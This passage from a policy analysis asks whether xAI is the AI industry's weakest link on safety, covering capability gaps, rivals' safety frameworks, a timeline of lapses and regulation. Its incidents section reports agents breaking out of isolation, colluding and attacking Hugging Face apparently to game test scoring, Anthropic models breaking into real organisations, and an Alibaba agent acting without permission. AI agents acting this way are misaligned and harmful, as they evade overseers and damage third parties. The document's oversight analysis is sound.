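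That prediction gives a rough estimate of Anthropic's lead, meaning how long xAI would need to catch up if Anthropic stopped improving its models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. If Grok 5 passes it in January or February 2027, the lead at release was about four months. This is probably an underestimate, because it relies on Musk's forecast for his own product. Anthropic had also released two stronger models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the day before Musk's remark.

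A lag of four or even eight months makes little difference to some dangers. Grok 4 scored at expert level in virology, and it remained just as capable after Anthropic released a better model. A would-be poisoner or bioterrorist only needs a model that is capable enough, even if others rank higher.

How far a developer trails the leading models matters more in hacking, where the newest models can do things that older ones could not. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. Until Grok can do the same, nobody can exploit xAI's weak safeguards to get that ability. Grok may reach that level soon, since Grok 4.5 came third on CyberGym in July by xAI's own revised figures.

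### Computing power and signs of retreat

xAI has the means to catch up. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, xAI's newest data centre, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and a company with this much of it can recover from a poor year. The 16-point jump from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 shows how quickly xAI's position can change. For Grok 4.8 the company rewrote much of its training software in C and C++ with help from engineers at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite business, though IBTimes UK points out that new supporting software does not by itself make a model's answers more accurate.

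There are also signs that xAI cannot turn all this capacity into better models. SpaceX leases some of its computers to Anthropic, which suggests that Grok does not need them all. xAI's main product for programmers also sends work to competitors. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool, in August and announced on 30 November that it would merge Cursor into Grok Build. Users can still choose models from Anthropic and Google instead of Grok, according to Business Insider Japan's *AIコーディングの主導権獲得を目指すSpaceX、CursorをGrok Buildに改称*.

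OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models from Grok Build on 12 November because it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use. On 2 December it agreed to keep them available, with stronger protections governing how customers and SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Grok Build will also offer OpenAI's most capable models.

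This is weaker evidence of retreat than it looks. Cursor sold a choice of models before SpaceX bought it, and its managers call that choice a core strength. A company can offer rivals' models without giving up on its own, though it would have less reason to if its own coding model were the best. Musk's plans for Grok 5 make sense only if xAI still intends to compete at the frontier. It is safer to assume that xAI is some months behind and could close the gap with one good release.

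### The gravest agent incidents happened elsewhere

The worst known incidents with AI agents in 2026 came from developers with much more extensive safety programmes than xAI's, which suggests that weak programmes do not lead directly to accidents.

In July, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it.

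At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured hacking tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. Google and Meta have also disclosed agent incidents. The Future of Life Institute records that an Alibaba agent acted without permission, and the institute's experts credited Alibaba with handling this properly.

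The 2026 index came out on 7 July, the same day as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. The experts who graded the companies had noticed a related weakness. They criticised the whole industry for paying too little attention to the risks of using models inside the company, and OpenAI had told them that outside testing was finished only after a period of broad internal use. They still put OpenAI first because its programme of tests was the broadest, although a broad programme of hacking tests also creates more chances for a test to escape.

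Nothing comparable has come to light at xAI. It may have had fewer accidents. Its agents may also have been weaker, though that would explain the lack of known incidents in the spring better than in the summer. In July, Grok 4.5 did as well as GPT-5.5 on a separate index of coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis. Opus 4.7, one of the Anthropic models that broke into a real organisation, was not among the three models ranked above Grok 4.5, so an agent apparently does not need to be much stronger than Grok 4.5 to do this kind of damage.

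Less disclosure is at least as plausible an explanation for the lack of known break-ins by xAI's agents. The earliest break-in by an Anthropic agent stayed out of public view for about three months, until Anthropic disclosed it. The one by an OpenAI agent became known through its victim. If an xAI agent broke into a company unnoticed, the public would learn of it only if xAI looked for the break-in and reported it. The Grok 4.5 card gives no results on loss of control, and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey.

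The effects of running fewer risky tests and disclosing fewer accidents multiply. If xAI ran a third as many risky agent tests as OpenAI and disclosed half as large a share of its accidents, it would have a sixth as many known incidents with the same level of care. The absence of a known incident is therefore weak evidence that xAI is careful, and no evidence that it has secretly had a disaster.

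The incidents count against xAI being the main source of danger in every area. Risk depends on a developer's capabilities as well as its care, and the known accidents in 2026 involved the developers with the strongest agents. xAI looks most like the weakest link in deliberate misuse, because FAR.AI found its safeguards the cheapest to bypass. The public record of accidents with agents implicates OpenAI and Anthropic more than xAI.

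### Open-weight models

Even for misuse, xAI is not the only candidate for weakest link, because some developers release open-weight models. They publish the model's weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own or rented computers. Users can retrain the model until it stops refusing and run it without the filters a company places around its chatbot. No company monitors their conversations or can close their accounts. xAI can block a $58 attack on Grok once it learns of it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

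Open-weight models have caught up with Grok, so they can no longer be dismissed as too far behind to matter, as they usually were for years. When Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, it was ahead of every open-weight model. Nine days later Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored three points higher. If Kimi K3 gives an attacker the same help as Grok 4.5, then xAI's poor safeguards add little to the danger, and fixing them would do little to reduce it.

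The index's grades are of limited use here because they don't cover Moonshot AI, the developer just above xAI in strength, so they can't show whether xAI is the less careful of the two. Mistral, which came last of the nine companies graded, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral has a point about methods, since a company that releases weights cannot monitor every user and should not lose marks for that. But an unmonitored model is equally dangerous whatever the reason, so an open developer has to take its precautions before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data.

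Grok is still easier for many people to misuse, because anyone with an account can type a jailbreak into it, whereas a model as large as Kimi K3 needs expensive hardware and some skill to retrain. General intelligence scores are also a poor guide to any one danger, since Kimi K3 could be better than Grok at mathematics and worse at virology. Only a direct comparison between a jailbroken Grok and the best open-weight models with their refusals removed would settle which is more dangerous. Until somebody publishes one, the case for xAI as the weakest link in misuse is strongest when Grok is ahead of every downloadable model. In July 2026, going by general scores, that lead lasted at most nine days.

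## Did other developers loosen their rules because of xAI?

Since xAI signed the Seoul commitments, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all loosened rules or released models without a timely safety report. All three had written competitor clauses into their safety frameworks, so xAI could have prompted some of these changes. But the three companies also compete with each other, answer to investors and face the same technical problems, any of which could have led to the same changes.

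### The competitor clauses

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that one area if it meets three conditions:

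- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

The first condition is easier to meet for misuse than for accidents. If Grok would help an attacker anyway, OpenAI could argue that dropping ChatGPT's refusal adds no risk, but a fault in Grok doesn't make OpenAI's own agents safer. The third condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards from falling below those of the careless rival, but they could still fall almost to that level.

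Critics immediately objected to OpenAI's statement, quoted in Fortune (2025), that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause is stricter than that quotation suggests, because the next sentence of OpenAI's announcement gives the conditions for any adjustment.

A less conspicuous passage of OpenAI's framework may matter more than the competitor clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, company leaders who recommend whether to release a model, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. That includes other companies' models above the same thresholds and any public evidence of how well those companies guard them. A poorly guarded Grok could therefore influence OpenAI's decision whether to release a model even if OpenAI didn't invoke the competitor clause, and the public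 would learn of it only if OpenAI mentioned it among its reasons.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a vaguer clause. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because society gains little if only some developers protect their models. In that passage, Google did not specify what would trigger a change or what minimum it would keep to.

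Anthropic put its clause in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it introduced in 2023. In the version in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic said it might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more careful than the other developer.

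None of the three companies is known to have announced that it used its clause. Grok might well have given them grounds to do so. Grok 4 scored at expert level in virology and went on sale six weeks before xAI published any safety results, and a year later Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of four leading models to break. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to acknowledge using their clauses in some form, so their silence is evidence that they did not relax their safeguards in this way. But it is weak evidence, because a company that wants looser rules can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

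### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out what the company would do if a model needed "ASL-3", a package of protections against misuse and theft, and the company could not provide it immediately. Anthropic would first use interim measures of equal strength, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from sale, or delete the model's weights if the problem was weak protection against theft. It would also stop training any model of comparable or greater ability until its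 security met the standard. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to go that far.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

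- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument themselves. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

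If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

This reverses the default under the old footnote, where a careless rival could give Anthropic a reason to relax. In version 3.0, the promise to delay begins only when rivals are either well behind or demonstrably careful. The word "all" in the second condition makes it a weakest-link rule. If OpenAI and Google could show that their most capable models were safe, but xAI could not do the same for an equally capable model, Anthropic's promise would not apply, however small xAI's market share. The provision concerned the future, since two weeks earlier Anthropic (2026) had judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of an easier threshold for automating AI research.

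The new policy also adds a disclosure rule. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain how its abilities and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. If this reasoning plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the policy with the board.

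Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, the federal government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness and growth. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, according to which the strictest standard is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

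The policy itself contains a fourth reason, which is essentially the weakest-link argument. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the closest it came to describing a company like xAI. But it added that the situation had not yet arisen, so in its view xAI had not yet caused this danger. By then xAI had started selling Grok 4 without a model card and had broken its own MASK limit, and the image scandal was a month old.

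*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher from the watchdog The Midas Project, quotes two people who worked on Anthropic's policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME magazine that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Crossing a threshold for such capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown while rivals kept building. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

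Both reasons would apply even if the rivals were careful. A company that stops for six months loses customers to a careful competitor as surely as to a reckless one. Kaplan's complaint was about speed, and in February 2026 the companies best placed to overtake Anthropic were OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic remained cautious in some ways after dropping the promise. According to Dario Amodei, its chief executive, the company had its first models of the powerful Mythos class that same month but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He estimates that Anthropic lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. His account comes from a reply to a critic in the autumn of 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter, thezvi. Amodei was defending his company, but the dates are easy to check.

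Anthropic has since tried to reassure its critics, but it has not restored the promise. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and by July it had written in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

### A thinner document for California

Anthropic had already separated its legal duties from its voluntary promises. California's new law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. It could have used its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards tied to them. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without changing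 the document it had written for the law.

Nathan Calvin, the AI regulation advocate whose criticism Amodei was answering, says Anthropic was the first company to do this. He also points out that the document has no binding provisions on models that a company uses only internally. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended both the compliance framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point about the main policy, which Anthropic revised four times between February and July 2026. A company that risks a penalty for breaking any of its promises will probably make fewer.

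OpenAI now also has two documents. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's law and the European Union's code of practice, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Even in the legal document, OpenAI says it does not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

xAI at first did the opposite and kept both of its numeric limits in the framework it wrote for the same law. If Calvin is right about the order, the developer with the best safety grades set the precedent for the thinner document, and xAI was briefly the stricter of the two in what it put before the regulator.

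### Did anyone name xAI?

OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer", Anthropic's old footnote refers to "another actor", and Kaplan spoke of competitors. None of these statements mentions xAI, and some of them could equally describe OpenAI, Google, Meta or several Chinese companies.

Companies have reasons not to name a rival in a policy document, which could start a public quarrel or a lawsuit, but OpenAI does name rivals when it borrows from them. In footnotes to its Preparedness Framework, it notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Anthropic also believes that its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. In the documented borrowing between these frameworks, companies have therefore copied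 careful rivals and added safety work.

In July 2025, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers, Nolan reported. His public criticism is a sign that the norm of publishing safety reports still had some force. But Marks was speaking for himself, and Anthropic dropped a much larger commitment seven months later.

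### Who lapsed first?

If other developers loosened their rules because of xAI, its lapses should come before theirs. The table lists the main cases and marks the first of each kind. The order doesn't show how serious each case was, since a late report can be minor or serious.

| Date | Developer | What happened | Reason the company gave | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Admits finishing tests three days late; extends the interval between tests from three months to six | To avoid rushed tests | Broken rule (first); loosened rule (first) |
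| 2 Feb 2025 | OpenAI | Releases Deep Research, a research agent; the model card follows on 25 Feb | – | Late report (first) |
| 17 Feb 2025 | xAI | Releases Grok 3 without a model card | – | Missing report (first) |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Google | Releases Gemini 2.5 Pro; the model card follows about three weeks later | The release was experimental | Late report |
| 14 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-4.1 without a model card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model | Missing report |
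| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Removes persuasion from its framework | Persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm | Loosened rule |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrows the insider threats its security must withstand | The main risk was jailbreaks rather than theft | Loosened rule |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI | Releases Grok 4; the model card follows after 42 days | – | Late report |
| 28 Aug 2025 | xAI | Releases Grok Code Fast 1 above its MASK limit | The limit did not suit a coding model | Broken rule |
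| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics say its rules required | The wording was ambiguous | Disputed compliance (first) |
| 12 Feb 2026 | Google | Updates Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing new risk tests | Tests of the earlier model applied | Disputed compliance |
| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause | Ambiguous thresholds, politics, requirements too hard to meet alone | Loosened rule |
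| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Drops its numeric limits | None | Loosened rule |

Meta does not appear because its known shortcomings, such as its failure to keep every part of the Seoul commitments, have no single date.

xAI came first in releasing a major model with no card at all, and Google and OpenAI had lapses of their own within two months. It may have led by more than the table suggests, since Nolan notes that xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests. This is the best case for xAI as a bad example. But Google and OpenAI did not point to Grok. They argued that their usual practice did not cover the model in question, because it was experimental or not at the frontier. xAI used a similar argument four months later, when it said that its honesty limit did not suit a coding model. If anyone copied an excuse, it was more likely xAI.

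The largest changes to the rules came in the reverse order, with Anthropic dropping its promise to pause first and xAI dropping its numeric limits four months later. Anyone who blames xAI for Google's late report because of the timing would also have to blame Anthropic for xAI's June framework. There is no direct evidence for either claim.

The timing of rivals' changes is weak evidence that xAI caused them, because xAI lapsed so often. Every day from 17 February to late November 2025 was within three months of an xAI lapse, counting those in the table and the deadline it missed in May 2025. A rival that loosened a rule on any day in that period would have seemed to be following xAI.

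Two of the disputes from February 2026 show how a company can loosen a rule by interpreting it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classed as High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself misbehaves, before the company uses the model widely internally. OpenAI argued that this applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher recounts that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. Their reading seems stronger, because the requirement itself has no such condition. But OpenAI's reading has some basis. The framework links one of the dangers of hacking to long-range autonomy. It also lists long-range autonomy as a research area, where the potential response is a report on misalignment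 safeguards for any model with High or Critical capabilities.

The case against Google depends on an inference. Google promises in its framework to run new tests after a "material increase in performance". Its updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the tests of that model still applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model. Even if she is wrong, a score more than twice as high looks like a material increase.

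### Permissive products

Imitation of xAI is most plausible in products, because customers can see within seconds that one chatbot answers a question another refuses. xAI advertised this difference from Grok's first launch.

The clearest sign that xAI influenced another developer comes from Meta. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported that they refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok did, and described these results as progress against bias. So at least one large rival measured its political answers against Grok's. But discussing abortion or immigration does not make a chatbot more dangerous, and Meta did not claim to have copied how Grok handles questions about weapons or hacking.

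The record on companions and sexual content is more mixed. Meta introduced chatbot characters with distinct personalities in 2023, almost two years before xAI launched its flirtatious animated companions in July 2025. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexual content for adults. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that not putting a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT was an example of the company turning down growth, which many took as a dig at xAI. Two months later he announced that verified adults could use ChatGPT for erotica from December. He said OpenAI had been restrictive because of concerns about users' mental health, but now had better tools to address those concerns and wanted to treat adults like adults. The feature did not arrive in December as planned.

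OpenAI may have changed its mind after seeing Grok's companions succeed, or it may have been carrying out a plan it had made public 14 months before those companions existed. Altman's announcement fits both explanations equally well. His August remark shows at least that OpenAI was watching xAI, so competition could have affected the timing even if the idea was OpenAI's own.

Biology is a better test, because loosening a biology filter could help someone build a weapon. Amodei says in the reply that thezvi reproduces that Anthropic's filters block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. Such advertising puts competitive pressure on Anthropic to loosen its filters. Amodei says Anthropic has kept them because it has seen worrying results in its trials and blocked possible attempts to misuse its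 models for bioweapons. He does not name the competitors, so xAI may or may not be among them. If the filters do lose Anthropic customers, its decision shows that a developer can keep strict rules where it thinks the danger is severe, even when rivals are more permissive.

### Other explanations

Competition among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic explains more of the changes than xAI does. Within 20 days in February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Deep Think and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. xAI changed owners, lost two co-founders and reorganised its staff that month, so it was unlikely to be the rival they feared most. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework of April 2025 came shortly after reports that the company had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. A company that wants to release models faster has a reason to shorten its tests whether or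 not xAI publishes a model card.

Investors add to the pressure to loosen safety rules. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, quoted by Gallagher, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and suppliers of computing power who pay for training runs costing billions of dollars would not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. They made this prediction seven months before Grok 3, and it did not depend on any one company being careless. It has held up well for Anthropic's promise to pause, but less well for the company's decision to hold back Mythos.

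Some of the old requirements were also hard to meet or measure, regardless of what competitors did. Biology tests gave ambiguous results, and the strictest security standard was impossible to meet. Anthropic narrowed its security rule in May 2025, the same month it switched on the ASL-3 protections, so the deadline for meeting its own standard is a more obvious cause than anything xAI did. These reasons are convenient for the companies that give them, but outsiders can partly check them.

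Federal policy also mattered, because Anthropic had hoped that governments would turn its voluntary thresholds into rules for everyone, removing the disadvantage of being careful alone. The federal government showed little interest, so the disadvantage remained. China's role is harder to assess. Amodei supports limits on AI chip exports to China because he thinks democracies should negotiate on AI safety from a position of strength, so he clearly has Chinese developers in mind when he thinks about Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic did not mention China in its stated reasons for version 3.0.

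xAI was probably not necessary for any of the major changes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still have had each other to race against, the same investors and the same unworkable thresholds. It may have contributed to some of them by making a missing model card look less unusual, or by adding one more competitor to those Kaplan had in mind. An internal message or testimony from a former employee could show this, but neither has become public.

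The new rules may eventually produce better evidence. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain how it compares with its rivals if it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because their models are dangerous too. OpenAI must announce any use of its clause and show that it is still more careful than the developer that triggered the clause, which would be very hard to do without identifying that developer.

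## What has made xAI change its conduct?

Since July 2025 xAI has published a finished safety framework, begun to issue model cards, restricted Grok's image tools and accepted new contract terms from OpenAI. Each step came after outside pressure. But xAI seldom explained why it acted, and several kinds of pressure often arrived in the same month, so a demand may not have caused the change that followed it. It is easier to establish how quickly xAI moved, how much of a demand it met and whether the change lasted.

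### Criticism from rivals' researchers

In July 2025 safety researchers at two competitors publicly criticised the release of Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment on a competitor but found xAI's approach "completely irresponsible". He objected that xAI had published no model card and no results from dangerous-capability tests. He also said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its companion characters amplified the emotional dependence that chatbots can already cause. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, called the release reckless. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least did some safety assessment before a release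 and documented their findings.

On 20 August, about five weeks later, xAI published its framework and a model card for Grok 4. The card supplied much of what Barak and Marks had asked for, so this is the best evidence that peer pressure has changed xAI's conduct. But xAI had other reasons to publish that month. It had missed its own May deadline for the framework, California's legislature was considering a bill that would make frameworks compulsory, and xAI had just agreed to sign a European code that calls for a framework. The criticism is more likely to have prompted the card than the framework, because it concerned one model that was already on sale without a card.

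xAI did nothing visible about Barak's complaint over companions. It restricted their sexual conversations more than a year later, for British users only, after talks with a regulator.

Public criticism achieved less after xAI broke its own honesty limit with Grok Code Fast 1. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, who had spotted the breach, told The Information that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". xAI kept the limit in its policy and narrowly met it with Grok 4.1, but had dropped it by the end of June 2026.

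The model cards have survived much better. Anyone can see that a card is missing, and a rival's researcher can point it out in a sentence. It takes more work to notice that a 28-page card omits a persuasion test, and that kind of omission attracts far less attention.

### California's transparency law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The main duties for a company of xAI's size are these:

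- It publishes a safety framework, follows it and reviews it at least once a year.
- It publishes a report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report includes the results of risk assessments and explains what part outsiders played in them.
- It reports a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025).
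- It gives the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, and maintains channels for whistleblowers, who can sue if the company retaliates. Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* lists both duties.

The law affected xAI before it came into force. xAI wrote its new framework expressly to comply and dated it 30 December 2025, two days before the deadline. No other change to xAI's safety rules has such a clear cause. The law's whistleblower protections came too late for Devin Kim, whom xAI had dismissed three and a half months before they took effect.

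xAI's compliance since then looks doubtful in two places. It began selling Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, six days before the date on the model card. If no other document on its website contained the required information on launch day, xAI broke the law. SB 53 also requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. The June 2026 framework gives no reason for dropping the two numeric limits, so xAI would have had to explain the change somewhere else. California has announced no enforcement action against xAI over either point.

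A penalty would be small in any case. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. SpaceX took in $14.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every nine minutes, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the fine.

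SB 53 also leaves most of the substance to the companies. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The approach suits a field that changes quickly, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. But it works badly with a company that writes vague rules, because the state can hold xAI only to the definite commitments in its framework.

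The threshold for reporting incidents is also high. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack fell below the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A similar break-in by Grok might therefore legally go unreported. California has since tried to strengthen its checks on AI developers. In September, Newsom signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent audits of AI systems and the other a state registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

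### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. On 31 July 2025 xAI said that it would sign only the safety chapter. It wrote on X that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would badly damage innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. xAI could have refused all three chapters, as Meta did, so its decision to sign one suggests at least some interest in safety rules.

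The code may have shaped xAI's June 2026 framework. The framework covers the same four risks that the code requires signatories to assess, from weapons of mass destruction to harmful manipulation. It also replaces xAI's numeric limits with terms that the code uses, such as "risk tiers" and acceptable risk. Signatories give their full framework to the European Commission's AI Office and may publish a summary, so xAI could have thresholds that the public has not seen. Unpublished thresholds would be a better explanation for the missing numbers than indifference, but outsiders still could not check Grok against them.

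The EU can impose much larger fines than California. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission's power to impose them on developers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026. If SpaceX earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, 3% would be about $1.7 billion.

### Laws that xAI chose to fight

While it was preparing to comply with SB 53, xAI sued to block another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In its complaint of 29 December 2025, xAI called the law an "unconstitutional trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the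 First. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the law modest on its face and notes that California had not yet enforced it. xAI still complied, publishing a disclosure about its training data in the same month it sued.

According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, again on constitutional grounds. In July it sued Minnesota over a law on AI tools that make sexual images of real people. *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes* (Gantert, 2026) reports that Minnesota can impose a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Two unlawful images could therefore bring penalties equal to the maximum for a violation of SB 53, and Grok had produced millions of sexualised images of women in January.

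These cases suggest that xAI resists laws that could expose its secrets or cost it a lot of money, and accepts those that let it write its own rules. Its cooperation with SB 53 is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a law with fixed safety thresholds and heavy penalties, though its constitutional arguments may still be right.

### Bans and investigations after the image scandal

Officials had warned xAI about sexual content before the scandal. In August 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and two territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including xAI, promising to use every power they had to protect children from predatory AI products. Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids* quotes their closing warning: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The letter was mainly a response to Meta's chatbots, and xAI may not have thought it applied to Grok.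 The image-editing tools arrived on X four months later.

xAI reacted much faster in January 2026, when officials began to block and investigate the product. The order of events matters here. Scripps News describes the limit on non-paying users as a response to bans in Malaysia and Indonesia and to inquiries elsewhere. But X introduced that limit on 8 January, Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. The bans cannot explain the paywall, though they may have contributed to the broader restriction on edits of real people, which X announced on 14 January.

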